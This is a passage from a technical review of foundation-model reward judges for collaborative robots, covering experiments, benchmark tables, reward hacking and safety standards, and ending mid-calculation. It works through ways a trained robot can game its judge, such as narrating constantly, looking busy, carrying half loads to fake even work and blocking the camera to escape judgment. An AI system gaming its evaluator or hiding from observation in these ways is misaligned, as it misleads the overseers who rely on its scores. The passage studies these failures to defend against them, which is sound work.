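The negotiation task was the only one in which GPT-3 judged the agent's behaviour while the agent was learning. The agent, Alice, divided books, hats and balls with Bob, a simulated partner first trained on records of negotiations between people. Each item was worth a different number of points to each of them, and neither knew the other's values. They could propose a division, insist on it, agree, disagree or end the conversation. If they did not agree, both scored nothing.

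GPT-3 received three example negotiations with explanations, then judged whether Alice had negotiated in the requested style. The styles were versatile (never making the same proposal twice), stubborn (repeating the same proposal), competitive (scoring more points than Bob) and push-over (scoring fewer points than Bob).

The agent trained to be a push-over scored 2.95 points fewer than Bob on average and always reached an agreement. The competitive agent scored 2.92 more than Bob but reached an agreement in only 88% of negotiations, and the stubborn agent did so in 82%. These measurements go beyond success at the task, since you can't tell from points alone how often an agent repeats a proposal. But Kwon and colleagues could calculate the accuracies only because each negotiating style is defined by a simple rule that a program can check, and there is no such rule for whether a robot was considerate.

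Labelling accuracy poorly predicted what the agents learned. GPT-2, a much smaller model than GPT-3, labelled negotiations about 15 percentage points less accurately, but agents trained on its labels did 49 points worse. Based on the averages in the table, about 75% of GPT-2's labels were correct, but only about 31% of its agents' negotiations showed the right style. The small network got half the labels right, and its agents did slightly better than GPT-2's.

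The kind of labelling error matters as well as the number of errors. For the versatile style, the small network labelled about as accurately as GPT-3, because it answered "no" 96% of the time and about 70% of the negotiations it saw were not versatile. A judge that always answered "no" would have been right about 70% of the time, but it would have given every episode a reward of 0, so the agent could have learned nothing. Anyone checking a judge of teamwork should therefore measure its accuracy on good and bad episodes separately, especially early in training, when good ones are rare.

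The wording of the user's explanations also affected the results. For the stubborn style, labelling accuracy was 0.97 with the original prompt, 0.91 when synonyms such as "obstinate" replaced the keyword, and 0.79 when the explanations changed or were missing. This suggests that a user who wants a "considerate" robot will get better results by explaining why a particular episode was or wasn't considerate.

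### Ten people choose a style

Kwon and colleagues then ran a pilot study with ten people, who had no exact definitions to follow. Each person chose a style, picked three negotiations that did or did not show it, and explained the choices. The researchers trained one agent on these examples and another on the same examples with the labels reversed. The participants rated how well each agent matched their style in ten new negotiations, giving the first an average of 3.72 out of 5 and the second 1.56.

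Four participants chose styles such as polite, considerate and compromising, which are close to collaborative norms. The result shows that a few examples can steer an agent towards a style that nobody has defined. The comparison was with an agent trained to do the opposite, so it doesn't show how much the method improves on an ordinary agent. The participants also read Alice's negotiations with a simulated Bob instead of negotiating with her, and people may like a stubborn negotiator more when they read about one than when they face one.

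GPT-3 is several generations old, and current models would probably make fewer labelling errors. The test would still be limited, because the judge received a complete and accurate text account of every episode and Bob did not learn or tire as Alice's behaviour changed.

### Rewarding a picture that fits a description

A robot at a table has no text account of what happened, so later projects used images. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *VLM-RM*, rewarded a simulated humanoid for looking like a written description. They used CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers (vectors) and learns to give an image and its caption similar vectors. If $u$ is the vector for the current image and $v$ the vector for the description, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

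$$R=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The description can be as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling". No one compares episodes, and the reward is available at every step. An optional refinement adds a neutral description, such as "a humanoid", and reduces the influence of image features unrelated to the difference between the two descriptions. This can stop an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the floor, from changing the reward.

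The humanoid learned to kneel, stand with raised arms, sit in a lotus position and do the splits. It struggled to stand on one leg, put its hands on its hips or cross its arms, which the researchers blame on the CLIP models' limited abilities. It learned to kneel only when the largest CLIP model they tried supplied the reward. They had no correct reward function for these poses, so people judged the results.

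The robot had no partner. A pose suits this method because one image shows whether the robot has achieved it. "A robot waiting for its partner to finish" is harder to recognise in an image because a broken-down robot looks the same.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP to train a team in simulated eleven-a-side football, where the only reward in the game was for goals. Standard algorithms learned odd tactics, with one player dribbling towards the goal while the others ran to the sideline or gathered in a corner.

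To discourage this, the researchers gave the players hints. CLIP compares a picture of the game with an instruction such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". Ma and colleagues treat the similarity as a *potential* $\phi(s)$, a score for the state $s$. The players receive the discounted change in this score:

$$F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The method multiplies $F$ by a constant and adds it to the reward for goals. This is potential-based shaping, the form of hint covered by the theorem on reward shaping. The proof relies on what happens when the hints are added up over an episode of $N$ steps:

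$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^N\phi(s_N)-\phi(s_0).$$

All the potentials between the first and final states cancel. The method sets the potential of the final state to 0, so the total is $-\phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The hints therefore add the same amount to the expected return of every policy and cannot change which policy is best. They also preserve the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no player could do better by changing only their own policy.

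For collaborative norms, this guarantee is a drawback. Suppose a judge assigns potentials during two table-clearing episodes, both starting at 0.20. In the first, the partners cooperate and the potential goes from 0.20 to 0.30, 0.25 and finally 0. Without discounting, the hints are +0.10, −0.05 and −0.25. In the second, the robot takes over and the potential goes from 0.20 to 0.15, 0.10 and finally 0, so the hints are −0.05, −0.05 and −0.10. The hints total −0.20 in each episode. If the task reward depends only on a clear table, both episodes have the same return, and the robot has no lasting incentive to cooperate.

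The hints can still affect which policy the robot finds, because training is limited and learning algorithms get stuck. Ma and colleagues rely on this, arguing that standard algorithms settle into the one-player attack and rarely escape it, whereas the hints lead the team to explore passing and formations. A designer who wants the norm to count in the end has to leave it in the final reward, for example by keeping the judge's score for the last state instead of setting it to 0.

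The researchers trained the team for about 28 million steps. Every 50 rounds of training, a second vision-language model watched a replay and selected the next instruction. In the run they describe, it chose attack, defend, dribble, attack, formation and dribble. By the end of training, the team won more often than teams trained with three standard algorithms, and more often than a team given hints based on how threatening each position on the pitch had been at the 2018 World Cup. It also did better than the same algorithm without hints on all six measures the paper charts: passes, shots, pass and shot success rates, possession and goals.

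Passing and possession are partial measures of coordination, but nobody asked people whether the play looked sensible, which was the stated aim. When the team was given a single fixed instruction, its style followed that instruction. An instruction to attack led to more shots, and one about dribbling led to more successful passes. This is some evidence that the instruction influenced how the team played as well as how often it won. All the teammates were simulated and learned together, so over millions of steps each could adapt to the others' habits, which a person joining the team would not know.

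### Reward code for two simulated cooks

A language model can also write the reward as a program, as in the iterative systems that trained the simulated humanoid. Urgun and Gungor (2026) applied this to a pair of simulated agents in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, which has not yet been peer reviewed. The agents share a kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked and earn 20 points for every soup they deliver. In one of the four kitchens, a counter separates them, so they have to hand over ingredients. In another, they can block each other on a circular path.

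At step $t$, agent $i$ receives

$$\tilde r_{t,i}=r_t+\lambda\,p_{t,i},$$

where $r_t$ is the shared reward for deliveries, $p_{t,i}$ is the extra reward from the program for that agent, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. Unlike potential-based hints, these extra rewards can change which policy is best. The language model wrote four programs, and the researchers trained a pair of agents with each. The model then received the results and wrote four more. The researchers chose the best program purely by the points earned from deliveries.

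| Kitchen | Delivery reward alone | Best program, first round | Best program, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced handovers | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Circular path | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Unequal access to ingredients | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The gains were proportionally largest where the agents depended on each other most. On the circular path, the paper reports an average of 0.15 deliveries without a program and 7.65 with the best one, and calls this a nearly twelvefold increase. But at 20 points per soup, 13 points is 0.65 deliveries, which also matches the twelvefold claim, so 0.15 is probably a misprint.

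The comparison was with agents rewarded only for finished soups, so it doesn't show whether the programs were better than hints a person might have written. Each winning program was also the best of up to four attempts, so some of its advantage may be luck.

Urgun and Gungor also report a measure of balance. For two agents that collect totals of $S_1$ and $S_2$ in extra rewards, it is essentially

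$$\Delta=\frac{|S_1-S_2|}{|S_1|+|S_2|}.$$

$\Delta$ measures how unevenly the program rewards the two agents. If one gets 6 and the other gets 2, $\Delta$ is 0.5. In the kitchen with forced handovers, $\Delta$ fell substantially from one round to the next. This doesn't show that the agents shared the work more evenly, because one could carry every onion while the program rewarded both equally. By another measure, each agent's actions became more closely related to the other's. This could indicate better coordination, but the actions of two agents that constantly block each other are also closely related.

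The language model saw these measures before writing new programs, but they did not affect which program won. A program that made one agent do nearly all the work would have won if it led to more soup. Both cooks were simulated and trained together, so the experiment measured productive coordination but did not test equitability or a human partner's experience.

### Preferences from people who watch

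In Srivastava, Wang and colleagues' *ROSETTA* (2025), people supply the judgements and models translate them into code. A person watches a video of a simulated robot arm and comments on it, for example "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." GPT-4o interprets the comment using the video and her earlier comments, then divides the task into stages. Another model, o1-mini, writes the reward function. For the comment above, it subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the speed exceeds 0.02. The researchers train up to three policies for each attempt at a reward, and the person chooses her favourite from the resulting videos.

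People hired online gave 116 preferences in 35 sequences. After 86% of the preferences, the person was more satisfied than before, and the average satisfaction score was 79%. The policies achieved the goal in the code 87% of the time. When people changed what they wanted, the method did better than two earlier systems for writing reward code, but it did about the same as them when people only corrected a mistake.

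People's favourite policy had the highest success rate in only 66% of cases. One person asked the robot to push a ball to a place beside a bin. She preferred a video in which the robot pushed the ball gently but never got it there to videos of policies that picked the ball up and placed it correctly. She cared more about the pushing than the position, but her words did not make this clear, and the success rate in the code measured the position. A robot partner could similarly misread someone who says "help me clear the table" and means that she wants to do it together.

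People asked for smoother movement, and one called the robot's speed "stressful to watch". These preferences about how the robot acts make *ROSETTA* more relevant to collaborative norms than its tasks with balls and cubes suggest. *ROSETTA* also measured satisfaction as well as success. However, its participants only watched the robot, and someone working beside the arm might judge its speed differently.

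Srivastava and colleagues also transferred some policies from simulation to a real robot arm that arranged three cubes. The average success rate was 72.5% after one preference and 80.0% after a second. This small test involved four sequences of two preferences each and no human partner.

### Adding a learned correction to written code

A method called CoRe combines written code with a judge. According to Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, it adds a correction learned from a vision-language model's preferences to a formal reward written as code. (This is Guoqiang Liang, not the Liang who led the work on *ROBOMETER*.)

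In the table-clearing example, such a correction would have to raise the ordinary episode above the other two. The hand-written formula scored it 18 points below the episode with the clean bowl and equal to the one with the pulled-back hand. The judge put it ahead of both, by 0.84 and 2.22 respectively.

Adding the judge's reward to the formula would leave the bowl far in front. If the designer instead fits a correction $c$ so that the combined reward explains the judge's choices, then

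$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma\big(R_{\text{code}}(i)+c(i)-R_{\text{code}}(j)-c(j)\big).$$

The correction now has to favour the ordinary episode by $18+0.84=18.84$ points over the bowl, but by only 2.22 over the pulled-back hand. A large correction like the first is useful to a designer because it points to a fault in the code, which here is that the formula rewards the robot for looking busy. She could fix that term and use the judge for the distinction that the formula lacks.

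### Training with people who take part

Robots have also learned from people who interact with them, but the feedback usually comes from those people. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed only studies in which real participants gave the feedback and researchers measured effects on both the person and the robot. Of the 199 records they screened, 20 qualified. Ten of these were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants. Five were larger, but their participants did not represent the robots' intended users.

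The most common measures of the person's experience were satisfaction and mental workload, with five studies each, while only one study measured trust. So even studies with human participants often assessed the robot as a partner by whether people liked the system and how mentally demanding it was to use.

Researchers often trained a policy in simulation first, sometimes with artificial feedback, and then refined it with people. A foundation-model judge would fit into the early stage, where it could replace feedback from simple scripts and spare people from watching a robot that still lacks basic skills, such as holding a cup. People would then correct a policy that already worked.

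Coroiu and colleagues also emphasise that people adapt to a robot while it adapts to them. Someone whose robot keeps reaching across her may start leaving the middle of the table clear. The robot then causes fewer interruptions without having improved, and a judge given only the later recordings may rate the teamwork as good. Testing with a fixed partner like Bob can't reveal this problem. Two simulated cooks do adapt to each other, but their reward doesn't account for how unpleasant it is to keep getting out of the way.

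### What current reward models can supply

The early experiments used models that are now outdated. For their survey, Liang and colleagues tested 27 current systems on 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The systems included general vision-language models and models trained to produce robot rewards. Human annotators had marked when each part of a task was completed and when it was undone, for instance when the robot dropped an object or knocked over a shelf.

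The table shows results for some of these systems with a single camera view. For attempts at the same task, Kendall's tau measures how closely the ranking by final score matched the ranking by how much the robot had completed. A setback is a moment when progress on the task was lost. The last column gives the share of reported setbacks that were real.

| Model | Ranking of whole attempts (tau) | Setbacks detected | Reported setbacks that were real |
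|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.60 | 20% | 69% |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer-4B | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |

The best systems rank finished attempts fairly well. The attempt that GPT-6.1 Sol or Flora-Rewarder scored highest at a task was the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, compared with fewer than half for a random choice. But none of the 27 systems tracked setbacks reliably. For every 100 real setbacks, GPT-6.1 Sol detected about 24 and reported about 9 that had not happened, while Flora-Rewarder detected 47 but raised about 227 false alarms.

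The results also depended on how many images a model received at once. The three general models in the table received images from the whole video in order. When GPT-6.1 Sol received only two images at a time, it detected 36% of setbacks, but only 33% of the setbacks it reported were real.

The systems had most trouble judging cases where a robot competently did something that broke the instruction, such as putting an object in the wrong place. General models often noticed a dropped object, but a misplaced one looks like progress unless the model checks the placement against the instruction. Many breaches of collaborative norms are similar. If a robot takes a plate its partner was about to pick up, the plate still gets cleared, and a judge can detect the fault only if it considers whose turn it was.

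None of the systems could report that the camera had missed the decisive moment. Most systems that compared two images reported progress even when the view showed nothing of the task. At a shared table, the person's arms and body would often block the view.

These tests measured whether the robot did what the instruction required, not how it treated a partner. Results for teamwork will probably be worse, because a partner's hesitation is harder to see than a dropped cup.

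Liang and colleagues argue that the accuracy a judge needs depends on its use. To choose the best of several policies trained in other ways, or to discard bad recordings, it only has to put whole episodes in roughly the right order, and the strongest systems can already do this when judging task success. Using the judge's output as the reward at every step requires much more accuracy, because training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the score, including behaviour that the judge wrongly scores highly. According to the survey, no system tested so far is accurate enough for that.

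## What goes wrong when a robot optimises for the model's approval?

A robot trained for the judge's approval can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is a form of reward hacking. Researchers usually test a judge on recordings of ordinary behaviour, where the episodes that would fool it may be rare. Training makes those episodes more frequent, so a mistake that affected one recording in a hundred can end up in every episode.

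### A judge that likes commentary

In Wachowiak and colleagues' study, GPT-4 overrated the need for a robot to announce its actions. Such a bias is harmless if it adds the same bonus to every episode, because the bonus cancels out when episodes are compared, but a bonus that grows with how much the robot talks can distort the comparison. In the following example, with invented numbers, a designer tests a judge on recordings of a robot helping to clear a table.

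| What the robot does | Share of recordings | People's rating | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps, and speaks occasionally | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| Gets in the way, and rarely speaks | 49% | 4 | 4 |
| Narrates constantly, and helps little | 1% | 2 | 10 |

In this test, the judge's scores correlate at 0.92 with people's ratings, and when two recordings come from different rows, it picks the same one as people do 96% of the time. But a robot trained to maximise the judge's score will narrate constantly in every episode. The judge's average score then rises from 6.1 to 10, while people's average rating falls from 6.0 to 2. Asking for comparisons instead of scores would not help, because with a 2-point gap in its scores, the judge picks the narrator over the helpful robot 88% of the time. The robot may also learn to talk before it learns to carry a pan, because talking is easier.

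A robot can win the judge's approval in the same way by looking busy. In ordinary recordings, a robot that moves is usually doing something useful, so a judge that treats movement as a sign of work will mostly be right, but it will also reward a robot that moves a clean bowl back and forth.

A robot can also make work look evenly shared when it isn't. Suppose the judge compares how many trips each partner makes to the kitchen, which is normally a fair guide to who did the work. If the person makes eight trips and the robot four, the robot could equalise the count by taking over two of hers, or by carrying half loads and making eight trips itself. The counts match either way, but with half loads the person still makes all eight of her trips. Carrying half loads may also be easier to learn, because it requires no coordination with her.

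### How much protection a correlation gives

*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* describes recent research on "correlated proxies". A proxy reward can correlate strongly with the true objective under a *reference policy*, which here is the policy that produced the test recordings. That correlation can disappear once a robot optimises the proxy hard enough.

A short derivation shows how this happens. Let $z$ be people's rating of an episode and $\tilde z$ the judge's score, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the reference recordings. If their correlation there is $\rho$, the judge's score splits into two parts:

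$$\tilde z=\rho z+e.$$

The error $e$ is the part of the score that has no correlation with people's ratings. It averages 0 on the reference recordings and has a variance of $1-\rho^2$. A new policy $\pi$ produces a different mix of episodes, in which $e$ may no longer average 0. How far its average can move depends on how much the mix has changed, which the chi-squared divergence measures:

$$\chi^2=\sum_x\frac{\big(p_\pi(x)-p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)^2}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

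Here $p_\pi(x)$ and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ are the probabilities of an episode of kind $x$ under the new policy and the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. For a positive $\rho$, it follows that

$$\mathbb E_\pi[z]\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\Big(\mathbb E_\pi[\tilde z]-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The left side is the real improvement over the reference policy. The right side is the judged improvement minus a penalty that grows as the robot's behaviour moves away from the reference. The inequality guarantees a real improvement only while the judged improvement exceeds the penalty.

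For the robot that always narrates, $\chi^2$ is 99. Its score from the judge rises by 1.94 standard deviations, but the penalty is 3.83, so people's ratings could fall by as much as 2.04. They actually fall by 1.96. For a robot that always helps and speaks occasionally, $\chi^2$ is 1. Its score from the judge rises by 0.96, the penalty is 0.38, and people's ratings are guaranteed to rise by at least 0.62. They actually rise by 1.00.

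The inequality also suggests fixing this by training the robot on the judge's score minus the penalty. In the example, the best policy by this measure never gets in the way and narrates constantly in about 4.5% of episodes. People's average rating rises to 7.7. The designer does not need to know that narration was the problem, because the penalty applies to anything that was rare in the recordings.

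The distance between the trained robot and the reference robot has to reflect whole episodes, because small changes to single decisions add up. Suppose a robot decides every second whether to speak, and training raises the probability from the reference robot's 5% to 15%. The trained robot averages nine remarks a minute instead of three. The reference robot would make nine or more in fewer than three of every thousand minutes.

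This protection depends on a good estimate of the correlation. If the designer tests the judge on only 100 recordings, there is a 37% chance that none of them shows constant narration. In that case, the judge looks perfect, the estimated penalty is zero, and nothing discourages the robot from narrating constantly. A cautious designer would assume a lower correlation than she measured.

### Robot failures that score well

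Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that reward models for robots are too generous because they learn mainly from successes. Failures are expensive to produce and can damage the robot, and researchers who train robots by imitation usually discard failed attempts.

Three reward models were tested on recordings from RoboArena, a project in which evaluators at several sites run robot policies and score the results. The test covered 723 tasks, with two to six attempts at each. For picking up and placing objects, the models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts in the same order as the human evaluator. For tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, the figure was only 52% to 62%, and guessing would give 50%. There were only 47 tool-use tasks, so those figures are imprecise.

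These percentages count mistakes in both directions, so they don't show by themselves that the models are too generous. Individual recordings provide evidence that they are. In one, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid struck the bowl, but all three models kept raising the reward. In another, a robot spilled nuts beside a plate while two of the models gave it increasing rewards. The lid case is more worrying for teamwork because the robot hit the bowl while making progress on the task.

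Unlike Tian and colleagues, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on these rewards, in *RoboReward*. They first had 22 vision-language models score 2,831 recordings of real robots from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and compared their scores with labels that a person had checked. Their own model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, and GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69. Accuracy varied greatly between sources of recordings. RoboReward 8B's error was 0.10 on one set and 1.39 on another, so a model with a low average error can still be unreliable in a particular kitchen or from a particular camera angle.

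The researchers then trained a robot arm on two tasks, putting a toy monkey on a towel and opening a drawer. The reward came from a human labeller, RoboReward, or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialised in reasoning about robots. Each success rate in the table comes from 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Average error on the benchmark | Success with the monkey | Success with the drawer |
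|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Human labeller | – | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10% | 45% |

The two models' average errors differ by only a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, yet the robot learned to move the monkey in half the trials with one reward and learned almost nothing with the other. Some of Gemini's mistakes were the kind that training exploits. It gave 5 out of 5 when the gripper was still holding the monkey above the towel, and again when the robot had missed the handle and the drawer was still shut. When the researchers asked for a description of the drawer video, Gemini described the fingers closing around the handle and pulling, so it seems to have filled in what usually happens next.

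Gemini also gave a 2 to a drawer that the robot had opened. A mistake like this slows learning, but the robot gains nothing by causing it again.

Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about tests on recordings than the narration example suggests. They trained policies on three simulated tasks, using versions of a reward model that differed in accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy on unseen recordings and the policy's eventual success. But a designer usually has only one reward model, and its average accuracy over many recordings doesn't show whether it has a fault that the robot will find.

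### Adding failures to the training data

Both groups tried to make judges stricter by showing them failures. Lee and colleagues created most of their failures from successful recordings. One method keeps the video and changes the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the new instruction is to clean the pot, and a partial success if it is to put the pepper on a shelf. Another cuts the video off before the robot finishes.

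The smaller version of their model had an average error of 0.85 when trained with both kinds of artificial failure, 1.08 without the shortened videos, and 1.45 without either kind. The error on the RoboArena recordings, which include real failures, hardly changed, so the artificial failures mainly helped with robots and scenes for which the model had no real failures.

A designer could adapt the first method to teamwork by changing the stated preference. A recording in which the robot carries all the glasses might be a good example for someone with a sore wrist but a bad one for someone who asked to carry them herself. Cutting videos short would not help, because a shortened video of considerate work still shows considerate work.

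Tian and colleagues added examples of real failures to the prompt of a method that uses GPT-5 as the judge, without retraining the model. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding images from recordings of the failures improved the ordering by about 8% on simple tasks. For pouring and tool use, the judge also needed an example of how the reward should fall at each moment of a failure, which improved the ordering by about 10%. The examples came from the same tasks as the test recordings, so the benefit for a new task may be smaller.

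Tian and colleagues argue that this is necessary even though large models have already seen many accidents in their training data, because such data rarely show a robot's behaviour together with a person's verdict on it. They also consider whether judges fail because a camera cannot record force or touch, and reply that the human evaluators judged these failures correctly without that information. That argument is convincing for spilled nuts but less so for teamwork, where a partner may hide her irritation from human onlookers as well.

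Another option is to estimate how uncertain the judge is about each verdict and distrust the uncertain ones. But without recorded failures, nobody can measure how often the judge confidently approves a failure.

Zhao and colleagues' plan to have confederates act out bad teamwork would supply examples that robot datasets lack. The confederates would probably act out faults they know from other people, such as ignoring a partner who is struggling. They might not think of carrying half-loads to make the number of trips match. The designer would have to add episodes from robots that had already trained on the judge to include such tricks.

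### Rewriting the question

Changing the judge's instructions takes less work than retraining the judge. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) starts from a clear case of reward hacking. A simulated arm had to fit a nut onto a peg, and a vision-language model judged from video whether it had succeeded. The model's reward rose steadily during training, but the robot never completed the task.

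On a similar task, putting a can in its place, the model passed every clip in which the robot succeeded, but also 26.1% of those in which it had not finished. A trained robot can do much worse than that figure suggests, because it can learn which unfinished states pass and produce one of them every time.

Their method needs three to ten demonstrations. Every clip that stops before the end of the task serves as an example of "not finished". A second model sees the current instruction and some of the mistakes it led to, and proposes a new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it increases

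$$\hat O=\text{TNR}+0.01\,\text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The small weight means that avoiding a false pass matters far more than recognising a success.

With the best wording for the can, the judge rejected every unfinished clip but accepted only 68.8% of the finished ones. This wording scored 1.007, compared with 0.749 for the original. A judge that always answered "no" would have scored 1.000, and the search sometimes got stuck on a wording that produced this behaviour. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the search from different starting points and with different models.

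The tuned instructions led to better policies than four other model-based rewards on four simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate was about the same as with a hand-defined success criterion. After about 100 episodes, it was 20% higher than with the untuned instruction. This is a direct comparison with a hand-written reward, but it covers one task and three training runs.

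Some of the new wordings were strange. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the model perceived it that way. Such an instruction could stop working when the lighting or the camera changes, and the researchers mention this risk of fitting the demonstrations too closely.

For a collaborative norm, the method would no longer supply negative examples automatically, so a designer would need recordings of inconsiderate work to find out which wordings lead the judge to approve of it. She could also include the same episode with and without constant narration, and reject any wording that made the judge prefer the narrated version.

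### Staying close to trusted behaviour and asking people again

To keep the robot near a trusted policy, a designer first needs a policy that is already acceptable. For teamwork, the robot could learn one by imitating a person who plays its part. It then improves on that policy with a penalty for moving too far away, which limits how much better or worse it can become.

Starting with good demonstrations does not guarantee a good policy. All the learning algorithms that Gumbsch and colleagues used in their comparisons drew on expert demonstrations, yet most of the model-based rewards produced poor policies. The method that Lee and colleagues used on their real robot stays closer to the original policy, because it changes only the random noise from which that policy generates its movements. With Gemini's rewards, the robot's success rate with the monkey still reached only 10%. That was no worse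 than before training, but the rate had started at 5%, so it had little room to fall. Neither experiment varied the distance from the trusted policy, so they don't show how much a penalty for moving away from it would help.

Fresh human checks work because training makes the judge's errors more common and therefore easier to find. In the invented example, ten recordings of the original robot have about a 10% chance of including at least one episode of constant narration. If the partly trained robot narrates constantly in 30% of episodes, ten new recordings have a 97% chance of including one. People are even more likely to find the problem if they look at the highest-scoring episodes, because the robot is learning to repeat those.

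In Christiano and colleagues' experiment with Pong, the policy learned to rally endlessly when people gave all their comparisons at the start, which supports checking repeatedly. There seems to be no published test of how often people would need to check a robot partner trained by a foundation-model judge. The answer probably depends on how fast the policy changes, so a designer could schedule checks by how far the policy has moved from the last one people approved, rather than at fixed intervals.

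New human verdicts also change the reward. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* warns that a robot which keeps old experience with its original scores will learn from two inconsistent objectives. The program has to rescore that experience or discard it.

### Five levels of trustworthiness

The same review, which has not been peer reviewed, proposes five levels of evidence that a reward is trustworthy. The last column applies them to a judge of table clearing.

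| Level | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format validity | The program can read the output | Every answer names one episode or "no difference" |
| Execution validity | The reward works on real inputs | A missing video frame does not produce an extreme reward |
| Semantic validity | The reward follows what the designer cares about | Extra narration does not raise the score of an unhelpful robot |
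| Behavioural validity | A policy that maximises the reward behaves well | People prefer working with the trained robot to working with the original one |
| Structural assurance | A property holds by design | The program caps the reward for communication |

The levels sort evidence, and passing one does not imply passing the others. The ranking test by Tian and colleagues assesses semantic validity, as would the user study that Zhao and colleagues planned. The robot experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Gumbsch and colleagues also provide evidence of behavioural validity, but only for robots that work alone.

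Structural assurance limits the damage from a bad judgement but doesn't correct the judgement. Suppose the narrating robot gets 10 points, 8 of them for communication, and the helpful robot gets 8 points, 1 of them for communication. If the program counts at most 1 point for communication, the narrating robot's total falls to 3 and the helpful robot's stays at 8. The cap works only because the designer thought of narration and asked for a separate communication score. She would need another safeguard against half-loads.

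The review also recommends letting a reward model abstain when it has too little evidence, for instance when something blocks the camera. The robot would then receive only the ordinary task reward. For collaborative norms, the designer has to set that fallback carefully. If the robot earns more when it is unseen than when the judge sees it getting in the way, it can raise its reward by blocking the camera.

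## Can physical safety be left to a learned reward?

Most of the faults described so far make a robot annoying to work with. If the judge makes mistakes about physical contact, the robot can also injure someone, so safety needs separate treatment.

Keeping out of a person's way, making her feel safe and not injuring her are separate aims. An arm that swings a fork past her face and always stops in time does not injure her, but she is unlikely to feel safe. Someone who trusts a robot may feel safe next to it even if its brakes are faulty. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, note that protecting a worker can include preventing psychological harm from threatening movements.

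### What the standards require

The international standard ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for industrial robot applications. The 2025 edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that share a workspace with people. It no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because the hazards depend on the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. A robot that handles hot metal bolts is more dangerous than one that handles boxes of paper tissues. The hazard would also vary at home, where the same arm could carry a towel or a bread knife.

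The standard covers three kinds of collaboration. In hand-guided control, a person steers the robot directly. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops before a person can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or strike.

The contact limits are maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body. There are separate limits for quasi-static contact, where the robot traps a body part against something, and transient contact, a brief knock from which the person can recoil. The annex containing these limits is guidance, while the annex on separation distance is binding. Engineers use the limits to calculate how fast the robot may move. Bricher and Müller (2025) report in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* that engineers often apply the lowest permitted speed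 to the entire workspace, which slows down the work even when nobody is near.

A robot can also be too weak to do much harm. ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robots themselves, now puts such machines in a separate class with lighter requirements for their control systems, as the consultancy IBF Solutions explains.

None of this applies directly to the laundry table. ISO excludes household products, service robots and places open to the public from ISO 10218-2. A home may contain children, visitors and pets, whereas the standard is designed around working adults. The standard's methods are still a useful example of what a safety guarantee involves.

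### How far away must the robot stay?

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before a person reaches it. Himmelsbach and colleagues give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

$$S_p=S_h+S_r+S_s+C+Z_d+Z_r.$$

$S_h$ is how far the person could move before the robot has stopped. $S_r$ is how far the robot travels before it reacts, and $S_s$ is how far it travels while braking. $C$ is how far part of her body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in measuring the person's position and the robot's position.

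COVR's *Maintain safe distance* (2021), a test protocol for factory robot arms, gives numbers for the person's side. The robot takes 0.49 seconds to react and stop. If the system cannot measure the person's speed reliably, it must assume she is walking straight towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, so $S_h=1.6\times0.49=0.784$ metres. Adding $C=0.2$ and $Z_d=0.05$ brings the total for this side to 1.034 metres.

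For the robot's side, suppose that it approaches her at 0.5 metres a second, reacts after 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly for the remaining 0.39. It travels 0.05 metres before braking and about 0.098 metres while braking. Allowing 0.01 metres for its own position error gives

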